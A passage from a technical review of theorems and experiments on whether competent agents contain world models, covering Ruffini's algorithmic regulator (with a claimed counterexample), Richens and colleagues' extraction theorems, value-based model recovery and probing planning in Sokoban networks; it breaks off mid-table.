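Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, instead measure information about how the environment works. For an environment with n states and m actions, they assume a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities and ask how much someone learns about these probabilities from being told which policy is optimal.

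The answer is exactly n log₂ m bits for any reward that depends on the state, unless all states have equal reward. This holds whether the agent maximises its average reward, its discounted reward (in which later rewards count for less) or, apart from a minor exception, its total reward over a fixed period.

The proof is a counting argument. A policy without memory or randomness assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. If a policy is optimal in one environment, swapping the effects of two actions in some state gives another environment, in which the policy with those two actions swapped in that state is optimal. By this symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties almost never happen. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the original set, which amounts to n log₂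 m bits of information.

For the learning thermostat with 30 possible temperatures and two heater settings, the shared information is 30 bits, one per temperature. Thirty bits can't determine the 1,800 transition probabilities, so an optimal policy for one goal contains far less than a world model. Harwood and colleagues contrast their result with work that extracts much fuller models from agents that can pursue many goals.

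The 30 bits also depend on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows that a switch stuck on "heat" is optimal also learns 30 bits about the environment, because it is optimal in only one in 2³⁰ of the possible environments. Without knowing that it is optimal, they learn nothing about the environment from the switch. Someone who already knew that heaters warm rooms and that the reward was highest at 20 °C could predict most of the policy, and would learn very little from it.

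Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a model takes inside the agent. They also list cases their theorem doesn't yet cover, including agents with memory, agents that see only part of the environment and agents that are only nearly optimal.

### The algorithmic regulator

These measures all require a probability distribution over states or environments. Ruffini avoids choosing one for each problem by using Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. A million zeros can be printed by a very short program, but the shortest program for a million random coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. No program can compute K for every string, but file compressors such as gzip give upper bounds.

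Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two programs that exchange symbols for a fixed number of steps, while the world prints a string that records the outcome. The "on" run is this string with the regulator working. The "off" run is the string when the regulator's output is always 0. The gap between them is

Δ = K(off run) − K(on run).

If Δ is positive, the regulator has made the outcome simpler, and Ruffini calls it a good algorithmic regulator. In a room, for example, the temperature record might follow the weather with the regulator off and cycle regularly around 20 °C with it on.

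The information that the two programs share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest description of both. M is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. Ruffini's definition of an internal model is that M is greater than zero.

The theorem concerns someone who sees the on run and wonders which world and regulator produced it. Before seeing anything, this person gives each program a probability that halves with every additional bit of length. Ruffini proves that, for any particular pair,

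P(W, R | on run) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. If M is much smaller than Δ, the pair is very improbable.

The proof combines three relations. First, the probability of a pair (W, R), given the on run, is roughly 2^(K(on run) − K(W, R)), because longer explanations are less probable. Second, K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R), by definition. Third, K(W) can't be much less than K(off run), because running the world's program with the regulator off produces the off run. Substituting the second and third relations into the first shows that the exponent is at most M(W:R) − Δ, plus a constant.

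From this Ruffini concludes that a regulator which greatly simplifies the outcome very probably contains a model of the world.

### A world with an off switch

Ruffini's appendix describes a world that multiplies its output by whatever the regulator sends. A regulator that sends 0 makes the output all zeros, although it may have almost no information about the world. This isn't a counterexample, because the regulator's output is also 0 in the off run, so the two runs are the same and Δ is zero.

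Reversing the switch creates a large gap. Let z be a string of a million random bits. The world prints z if the regulator sends 0, and a million zeros if it sends 1. The regulator always sends 1. The off run then has a complexity of about a million bits and the on run has almost none, so Δ is about a million.

The regulator's program might be only 50 bits long. M(W:R) can't exceed K(R), apart from a small constant, because knowing R can't shorten a description of W by more than R's own length. The regulator therefore shares at most about 50 bits with the world, even though the gap is a million bits. It works like a mute button, which silences a radio whatever the station is playing.

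Ruffini's theorem still holds here. It gives this pair a probability of at most about C × 2^(−999,950), which is correct for someone who has seen only the on run, because a million zeros give no reason to suspect that the world contains this particular z.

But anyone who has measured the gap has also seen the off run, and so knows about z. Every remaining explanation has to produce z, and a world with a switch plus a 50-bit regulator is among the shortest. The probability of that explanation no longer falls as z gets longer. Ruffini acknowledges that the probability in the theorem depends on the on run alone, and that the off run only supplies a number for the calculation. This makes the theorem much less useful as a test, because the low probability comes from leaving the off run out of the evidence.

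### From one pair to all pairs

Ruffini also makes a stronger claim, that the probability of M falling short of Δ by at least k bits is at most C′ × 2^(−k), for some constant C′. This would make mute buttons unlikely as a group. Ruffini presents it as a consequence of the bound on single pairs, but it doesn't follow, because there may be very many pairs with low M, and their small probabilities could add up to a large one.

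The world with the switch shows that the claimed bound is false. There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings z, and each gives a different world that the same regulator can silence. Almost all of these pairs of world and regulator have a gap close to the length of z and an M of at most about 50 bits. Given the on run, each pair has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) times a constant that accounts for the length of the description of the switch and the regulator, so their total probability is about that constant. The constant may be small, but it stays the same if z has a billion bits instead of a million, while the claimed bound shrinks to practically nothing.

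The argument still fails when we take the complexity of the off run into account, because doing so eliminates worlds whose off run is simple, which makes the worlds with a switch more probable.

The appendix makes a similar mistake in arguing that long programs are improbable explanations of a simple string. Ruffini shows that at most a constant times 2^(b − K(x)) programs of length b print x. Each has a prior probability of 2^(−b), so together they have a prior probability of at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)). The total for all programs that print x is also about 2^(−K(x)), so the calculation only limits the share from programs of length b to a constant, which does not decrease as b grows.

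A large gap does imply a model in some worlds. Suppose the world flips a bit of z wherever the regulator sends 1. To make the output all zeros, the regulator has to send z itself. More generally, anyone who has the regulator's program and the on run can work out what the regulator sent, and from that recover z. The regulator must therefore share at least about Δ bits of information with the world. Ruffini shows that, in worlds of this kind, a regulator sending random bits would simplify the output by Δ bits with probability at most 2^(1 − Δ).

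As in the addition and multiplication games, the important question is whether each disturbance needs its own response or one response works against all of them. The size of the gap isn't enough to tell which is true, so one also has to know how the world reacts to the regulator.

Ruffini's claim that an on/off thermostat shares information with the room is still plausible, but the installer's choice of switching band supports it and the gap does not.

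In the version of the paper published in *Entropy* in February 2026, Ruffini keeps both the theorem and the false bound. Ruffini also proposes finding agents in biological or simulated systems by trying different boundaries and choosing the subsystem that maximises Δ, but the mute button would score highly on this test.

Ruffini also argues that a good algorithmic regulator behaves as if it had an objective and a planner as well as a model. The objective is to make the outcome simple, and the planner is the regulator's policy, which Ruffini agrees every deterministic regulator has. A mute button, which never compares the results of two actions, therefore has a planner in this sense.

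*Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency*, a preprint from July 2026, cites Ruffini's theorem for the premise that whatever keeps a pattern stable carries a model of what it regulates. It uses that premise in a definition of agency meant to cover both bacteria and language models. The mute button is a counterexample to the premise, unless a few dozen shared bits count as a model.

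## Agents that can reach many goals

An optimal policy for a single goal shares too little information with its environment to determine a world model. An agent that can pursue many goals has, in effect, a separate policy for each, so its choices can reveal much more about the environment. Since 2024, several theorems have shown that these choices can determine an entire world model. These theorems come closest to what people usually want the good regulator theorem to prove, but they require the agent to be good at a rather special kind of goal.

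### Coping with changes in the environment

The first of these results concerns an agent with a fixed goal in a changing environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which earns a payoff. Someone then changes the environment, for example by holding one variable at a fixed value, and tells the agent what changed. The agent has to decide well without further training. If it can do this after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, then for almost all environments its decisions determine a causal model, a network showing which variables influence which and how strongly. The model covers every variable that affects the payoff, even those the agent can't see.

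The proof relies on finding the mixture of changes at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly betting on whether a patient will recover, and a treatment makes recovery 80% likely. In the changed environment, something prevents recovery with probability q, and otherwise the patient gets the treatment. The chance of recovery is then 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.5 when q passes 0.375, so a good agent stops betting on recovery at that point. An observer who finds the switching point can calculate the chance of recovery under treatment as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

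If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall from optimal when that shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt call their result a more precise, causal good regulator theorem. However, it assumes that the agent's decision affects the payoff only directly, not by changing the environment, so it doesn't apply to thermostats. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction in 2025.

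### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the state exactly, and chooses its actions deterministically.

The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require a particular action. Sub-goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and the sequence's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

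The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth n. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem places no conditions on how the agent works or how it was trained.

Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

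√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This holds for every transition, so the policy determines a complete world model. Richens and colleagues compare recovering this model with two familiar problems. Planning means working out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning means working out the goal from a policy and a world model. Here, the observer works out the world model from the policy and the goals.

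### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose that when the room is at 20 °C and the heater stays off for one step, the temperature drops to 19 °C with probability 0.3. An observer wants to find this number by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. Each goal offers two alternatives:

- switch the heater off now, and then see the drop at most k times in 50 attempts; or
- switch the heater on now, and then see the drop more than k times in 50 attempts.

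In each attempt, the agent must return the room to 20 °C and leave the heater off for one step. There is no time limit, so a competent agent can always complete all 50 attempts, but it cannot control how many end in a drop. The only decision that matters is the first action, which commits the agent to one alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k drops | Chance of more than k drops | Better first action |
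|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.33 | 0.67 | On |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | On |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 | Off |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Off |

As the observer raises k from 0 to 50, an optimal agent switches from "on" to "off" at k = 15, the median number of drops. The observer then estimates P as (15 − ½) / 50 = 0.29.

Fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each attempt. If the agent's failure rate is 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

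√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.07.

In this case the guaranteed bound is much larger than the actual error. An agent that chose the wrong alternative at k = 14 would succeed 45% of the time instead of 55%, a shortfall of 19%, which exceeds δ. At k = 15 the shortfall would be 24%. The agent must therefore switch exactly where an optimal one does, and the actual error is 0.01. The general bound is looser because it comes from an inequality that must hold for every combination of P, n and δ. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

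Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. At a depth of 1,001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy still reveals P to within 0.065. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If a fault occurs once in a thousand steps, the error at depth 101 can be 0.005, five times the fault's probability. With only 50 attempts, an optimal agent would always bet on "at most k", even for k = 0, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still behave as if the fault never happened.

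### The extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, collected by acting at random, with ten agents for each amount. They recovered a world model from each agent's choices alone, using a simplified version of the procedure in the proof. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

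| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, whatever the depth, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked well for agents whose average failure rate was low. This is encouraging, because real agents are also likely to be good at most goals and very bad at a few.

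However, the agents in this experiment already had explicit world models. Each one estimated transition probabilities from experience and used them to choose actions. When given an either-or goal, it calculated which alternative was more likely under its model. The extraction procedure recovered that model without direct access to it.

Most of the remaining error for the deepest goals was probably in the agent's own model. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, which matches the error in the table for those goals. The experiment shows that the extraction works, but it can't show whether an agent trained without a model would form one.

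### Next-step goals and a thermostat with a dial

At a depth of 1 the bound becomes infinite, which could mean either that short-sighted agents need no world model or that the proof is too weak to show that they need one. Richens and colleagues settled this for agents whose goals all concern the next step, such as "be at 21 °C or above after your next action". Their second theorem states that nothing can be learned from such an agent about the size of any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every goal of this kind.

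The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for next-step goals, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the policy can't rule out such an environment, so any transition probability from 0 to 1 remains possible. The policy does show how some actions compare. If the agent turns the heater on whenever the goal is a warmer room, heating must be at least as likely as not heating to warm it. But the agent needs to know only which action is best, and its choices don't show how likely that action is to achieve the goal.

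Nayebi connects this with an old problem with the good regulator theorem, which is that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control. Nayebi suggests that such policies fail once a task needs coordination over several steps, but a thermostat with a dial shows that even a task with several steps may not require an internal model.

A dial setting such as "reach 22 °C" is an "eventually" goal of depth 1, so neither theorem strictly covers it. Suppose the heater adds a degree with probability 0.3 at each step in one room and 0.9 in another. A thermostat that heats whenever the room is too cold, and not otherwise, is certain to reach 22 °C eventually in both rooms. Its behavior therefore reveals the direction of the heater's effect but not its strength.

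The thermostat could also be given a sequence of a hundred settings to reach, such as 20 °C, then 17 °C, then 22 °C, and so on. This is a goal of depth 100, and the thermostat still achieves it with certainty by the same rule. An agent that acted completely at random would also achieve it, because random actions eventually lead to every state in a finite environment of this kind.

Deeper goals therefore make the extracted model more accurate only when they offer a choice between alternatives whose chances depend on the transition probabilities. The dial has no setting for "whichever of these two outcomes is more likely", so the thermostat isn't a general agent in the theorem's sense. It has many goals, but they aren't varied enough to meet Wentworth's condition.

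### Random policies and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumed an agent that never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Random policies need a stricter limit on the failure rate. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two alternatives, and then carries out its choice perfectly, succeeds at least half as often as the best policy. If δ is one half, its choices may therefore reveal nothing. For any δ below one half, the observer can find the point at which the agent begins to choose "at most k" more often than "more than k". The error with N attempts is then at most

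√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this gives 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Randomising therefore hides some, but not all, of what the agent's choices would otherwise reveal.

Nayebi uses low average regret in place of optimality, and that is enough here too. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all k, subtracts one half and divides by the number of attempts. For an optimal agent in the room, this again gives 0.29. This version is easier to apply to real agents and helps explain why the extraction experiment worked even though every agent failed at some goals.

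Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies still holds when states are hidden, even if they all look the same to the agent. An agent without a thermometer can still choose its first action and then switch the heater on and off at random. Eventually the room will have been at 20 °C with the heater off 50 times, and the number of drops will follow the same distribution as before. The agent won't know when it has finished or whether it has succeeded, but its chance of success depends only on its first action. To choose that action well, it has to act as if it knew that P is 0.3.

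Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and explains that it depends on defining goals by the true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because acting at random would no longer be an optimal way to complete the attempts.

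Nayebi reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that low regret doesn't reveal the transition probabilities when part of the state is hidden. The bets in that work are about future observations, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. The two results are compatible, but Nayebi's seems more relevant to real agents, because a trainer can usually reward only what is observable.

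### A smaller set of goals

The number of goals of depth n grows with n as an exponential of an exponential, so competence at all of them is a strong requirement. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small subset, the bets with different values of k. But each bet is still complicated, because the goal has to list all the very many orders in which 15 drops could occur among 50 attempts.

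Cifuentes showed that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal can be met in two ways: the transition happens in all of r attempts, or it fails to happen in all of s attempts. The chances of success are P^r and (1 − P)^s. For P = 0.3 and s = 50, an optimal agent prefers the first alternative up to r = 14 and the second from r = 15. An observer can then infer that P lies between 0.292 and 0.302. In general, the error shrinks at least as fast as (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

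These goals are simple to describe but almost impossible to achieve. At r = 14, the first alternative succeeds about 48 times in a billion and the second about 18. The theorem still requires the agent to choose correctly between them, because δ measures failure relative to the best possible policy, however unlikely that policy is to succeed. An agent that learned by trial and error would practically never succeed at either, so its training would give it no reason to prefer one. The original bets avoid this problem because one of their alternatives always has at least an even chance of success.

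### Competence in some places and not others

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming that an agent is equally competent everywhere. They prove that if a memoryless, deterministic agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse than that on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that completes one step 99% as often as the best policy completes 500 such steps in a row less than 1% as often.

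Richens and colleagues correctly infer from their bound that, for any fixed failure rate below 1, the extracted model becomes as accurate as one likes if n is large enough. But an imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues consider can't keep its failure rate fixed as n grows, so this result doesn't apply to it.

Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time. Their goals ask the agent to choose between seeing the transition exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times in N attempts. The larger number is more likely whenever P is above (r + 1) / (N + 1), so an optimal agent's switching point places P in one of N + 1 equal intervals. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, the error is at most

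1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this bound is 0.04, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem. With 500 attempts, it is 0.027, and the original bound is better at 0.022. The second term doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows, because r and r + 1 drops are almost equally likely when r is near its most probable value, so an agent with a 10% tolerance can choose either without violating its failure rate.

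Lu and colleagues argue that the order of their bound, 1/N, is the best possible when δ is small. The square-root bound of Richens and colleagues is looser than necessary for a highly competent agent.

They also prove that an agent's behaviour doesn't identify the true dynamics unless someone has verified that the agent is competent. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer can always construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Suppose the agent in the room wrongly assumes that the temperature drops with probability 0.6. It switches at k = 30 instead of 15, and an observer who trusted it would estimate P as 0.59. The agent's choices on these bets would still look consistent. Richens and colleagues make the related point that if an agent acts consistently with its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model whether or not it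 is true.

Verification is difficult in practice because the observer needs to know how well the best policy would do, which depends on P. The filter Lu and colleagues use to select trustworthy transitions requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, which they suggest getting from a simulator or recorded data. Their method is therefore more useful for auditing an agent in a known environment than for learning about an unknown one.

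They tested the filter in a maze with 625 positions, using agents that planned with an incomplete model. When they put a key and a door at transitions that passed the filter, the agents consistently found near-optimal routes to both. When they put a pen and some paper at transitions that failed it, the agents behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Like the agents in the 2025 experiment, these had explicit models from the start.

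### Are the goals just questions about probabilities?

The bets in these proofs are almost direct questions about transition probabilities. To choose well between "at most 15 drops in 50" and "more than 15 drops in 50", an agent must determine whether P is above or below roughly 0.3. An agent that answers such questions correctly for every transition and every threshold therefore has information about every transition probability. Cifuentes acknowledges this, writing that the only reasoning comes at the first step and that the bets are otherwise independent of the world.

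The theorem turns a level of performance into a numerical guarantee and applies to any agent that performs well, however it works inside, so it isn't empty. But the objection does mean that the assumption of competence is the main thing to justify. An agent could be excellent at cooking, driving and finding its way around a city but poor at betting on how often a particular transition will occur in 50 attempts, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

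Richens and colleagues describe their goals as simple either-or navigation tasks. They think it likely that many other sets of tasks would also work, but leave finding them to future work. Their maintenance robot is an example of an agent with an either-or goal. If a competent robot chooses to repair the machine rather than search for an engineer, its choice shows that a repair is at least about as likely to succeed, which gives an observer one inequality between two probabilities. To pin down either probability to within 0.07, the observer would need many such choices with finely graded alternatives, which the proof supplies by varying k. Everyday goals might supply enough of them if they were very numerous and varied, but nobody has yet shown that they do. For now, the safest conclusion is that ordinary competence forces an agent to get certain comparisons right, which may amount to a coarse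 and patchy model.

### Information in the policy and a model in use

Another objection concerns what it means for a policy to determine a world model. In the proof, the policy is a function that gives an action for every goal and history, and the observer can consult it as often as necessary. The observer also finds the switching point and converts it into a probability.

An agent could handle the bets with a table that has one switching point for each of the room's 1,800 transitions. For the drop from 20 °C to 19 °C with the heater off, the entry is 15. These entries are the transition probabilities in another form, so the agent stores the content of a world model. But it only compares an entry with k. It has no procedure for combining the entries to predict what would happen if it heated the room for three hours and then stopped. It would need such a procedure to plan, and the theorem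 doesn't provide one.

The best reply is that the theorem is stated for agents that are competent at every goal up to depth n, and there are far too many such goals for a table to store an answer for each. An agent with that competence would need a compact way to work out its answers, and combining transition probabilities is the obvious one. This makes it plausible that a truly general agent has a usable model, but the argument isn't part of the proof, which uses only the bets.

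Richens and colleagues call learning the policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. They mention that researchers who study the inside of networks can test whether a network uses such a model by altering an internal representation and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. A procedure with access only to the policy can't run this test.

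Other parts of the paper are bolder. One heading reads "No model-free path to general agents", and the title of the proceedings version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), suggests that agents depend on their models. The heading is right if "model-free" means having no information about the dynamics, but not if it refers to training, because the theorem allows any training method, including those that never build a model explicitly. The heading also doesn't apply to controllers with narrower abilities, such as the thermostat with a dial.

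Yamin and colleagues ask more specifically what an agent has to keep in its memory when it isn't told which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a sufficiently competent agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state. The memory doesn't have to hold a transition model. In their test environment, a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one version, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. One bit of memory, recording whether they are swapped, is enough to act correctly, and the policy can contain everything else.

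In the experiment, a network without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, while networks with memory reached it 75% to 88% of the time. Once an agent had tried one arm and returned to the fork, a simple classifier could use the agent's memory to identify which version the agent was in with at least 97% accuracy. Yamin and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the next position at the fork from the agent's memory and its action. For memory, some agents used a recurrent network, which updates its internal state at each step. For the best of these agents, the predictions were wrong 17% of the time, while always guessing the most common outcome was wrong 46% of the time.

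They prove that such a decoder exists, but they assume that the memory can predict the values of special probe goals. Those values are averages over the possible next states, so the assumption is close to the conclusion. The trained decoder also makes the result harder to interpret, because it can learn facts about the environment that the memory doesn't contain. In the fork environment, it could learn where each action leads in each version and take only the one bit from the agent. Richens and colleagues raise the same concern about supervised methods in general, which can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the decoder or in the two together.

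## What is found inside networks trained without a model

Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models from their agents' choices, but those agents had explicit models from the start. Testing whether a model can form on its own requires agents that learned only values or actions. Researchers have calculated which transition probabilities an agent's learned values imply, to show what information the agent contains. They have also looked for plans inside networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and tested whether the networks use them.

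### Solving for the transition model

Many model-free agents learn action values. Q(s, a, g) is the total reward expected for goal g from taking action a in state s and then following the usual policy. These values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′|s, a) × M(s′, g), summed over the possible next states s′, where

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ × V(s′, g).

P is the probability of each next state, r is the reward for reaching it, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1.

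During training, the environment supplies the transitions, and the agent adjusts Q until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. Letcher and colleagues reverse this: they fix a trained agent's values and rewards and solve for the transition probabilities P. Each goal gives another equation for the same probabilities.

Suppose the room is at 20 °C with the heater off, and the next temperature will be 19, 20 or 21 °C. For the goal of a cold room, let M be 10, 8 and 4 for these outcomes, and let the learned value of leaving the heater off be 8.2. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 give that value, but so do 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the goal of a warm room, let M be 2, 6 and 10 and the learned value be 5.2. The first set of probabilities gives 5.2, but the second gives 4.8. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the first set is the only one possible that fits both goals.

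If an action can lead to N known states, N − 1 goals are enough for almost any choice of rewards. If any state can follow any other, the agent needs about as many goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues prove that training on one goal with many policies or discount factors is not enough, because some different environments would still give identical values.

When each action has only one possible result, a single goal can be enough. The action's value must equal M for one next state, so an observer can look for the state that matches. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already shown how to do this with one exact value function. The method fails if two states have the same value. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, for example, all positions five steps from the exit have the same value. Letcher and colleagues avoid this problem by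 adding a little random noise to the rewards, which makes ties almost impossible.

P-learning is the procedure used for continuous states and values stored in a neural network. A second network outputs a next state for each state and action, and gradient descent adjusts it until the Bellman equation holds as closely as possible. This second network is never given transitions from the environment, so it can't learn the dynamics from them as a trained decoder could. It does receive the reward functions, however, and in the continuous experiments it initially predicts that an action changes almost nothing.

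### A robot arm with four goals

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the fingertip to any of four points, each one unit from the centre, and rewarded them only for getting within 0.2 units of the target point. The reward did not depend on how fast the joints were turning.

The agents' values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the world model recovered from them had an error of 0.00012. This is probably because training makes each state's value agree with the values one step later, so the values can be wrong overall and still reflect where each action leads.

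The low model error means less if the arm barely moves in one step, because predicting no change would then also give a low error. Planning inside the recovered model is a harder test. Letcher and colleagues used a standard planning algorithm to find policies for three new goals, without any more data from the environment, and then tried them in the real simulation. The goals were a point twice as far from the centre, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. On all three, the policies earned close to the best possible return, averaged over ten trained agents. The speed goal is the strongest test of the three, because the agents had trained only on positions.

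They then trained ten agents at each of 42 network sizes, ranging from one to six layers and from 32 to 2,048 units per layer. Larger networks generally did better on the training goals and contained more accurate models. Across the 42 sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and its model error was −0.98, where −1 would mean that every better-performing size also had a more accurate model. The return on training goals had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the return of policies planned inside the recovered model. These correlations don't show that a better model made the agents perform better, because an agent with more consistent values would both choose better actions and give the extraction better equations to solve.

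FourRooms, a smaller environment with a grid of 68 cells, shows the effect of the number of training goals. The table lists how many were needed before policies planned in the recovered model did about as well as optimal policies on new goals.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Shortfall from the best return |
|---|---|---|
| Every move succeeds | 1 | None |
| Half of all moves go sideways | 4 | About 1% |
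| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | About 0.1% |

For the teleporting version, the theory guarantees success only with 68 goals. Letcher and colleagues made the extraction somewhat easier in the other two versions. In the first, the rewards included the random noise that prevents ties, and in the second, they told the solver that a move can reach only neighbouring cells.

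In MountainCar, a weak car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. One agent was trained on four positions and another on four speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can contain nearly the same model. They may be right, but the extraction could have introduced some of the shared error, because it used the same kind of network and the same starting guess both times.

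The method needs the agent's values and rewards, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn only a policy. Letcher and colleagues also haven't extended it to hidden states. The results don't show that an agent uses the model. The Reacher agent chooses an action by comparing a few values of Q and taking the highest. The planning algorithm came from outside the agent, which had no way to pursue a goal about speed on its own.

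### Decodable information and used information

Information in a system is decodable if an outside procedure can recover it. The system uses the information if changing it changes what the system does in the corresponding way. The metal bracket holding a thermostat to the wall expands slightly as the room warms, so the temperature is decodable from the bracket's length. But the thermostat doesn't use this information, because filing the bracket down wouldn't affect when the heater comes on.

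Researchers usually decode a neural network's internal activity with a linear probe, a weighted sum of that activity trained to predict some feature. A successful probe shows only that the feature can be decoded. To test whether the network uses the feature, researchers edit the activity so that the probe's prediction changes, then check whether the network's behavior changes too.

### Planning-like behaviour in Sokoban

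In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning. Their best all-round design, called DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers with a memory laid out like the game board. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

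After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A ResNet, a deep network without recurrence, solved 96%, and an agent designed to plan with an explicit model solved 84%. DRC(3,3) was trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues also found that making the agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. One would expect this if the network were planning while it waited.

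Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: generalising to new situations, learning from little data and using extra time. But a large collection of learned rules might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

### Finding a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC(3,3) agent and looked for two features at every square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Together, the features for all squares map the agent's future route.

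Linear probes predicted both features far better from the network's memory than from the picture of the board. The board was a necessary baseline because some future moves are obvious from it alone. Each probe was also very small, with only 160 adjustable numbers, so it could do little of the work of solving the puzzle.

The decoded plans improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps. In some levels, the agent first planned to push a box through a corridor where it would get stuck, then switched to a longer route that worked. It also extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) uses similar signs to check for planning, including predicting several steps ahead and revising routes that turn out to be blocked.

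To test whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They edited the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar strength with randomly generated probes.

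| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
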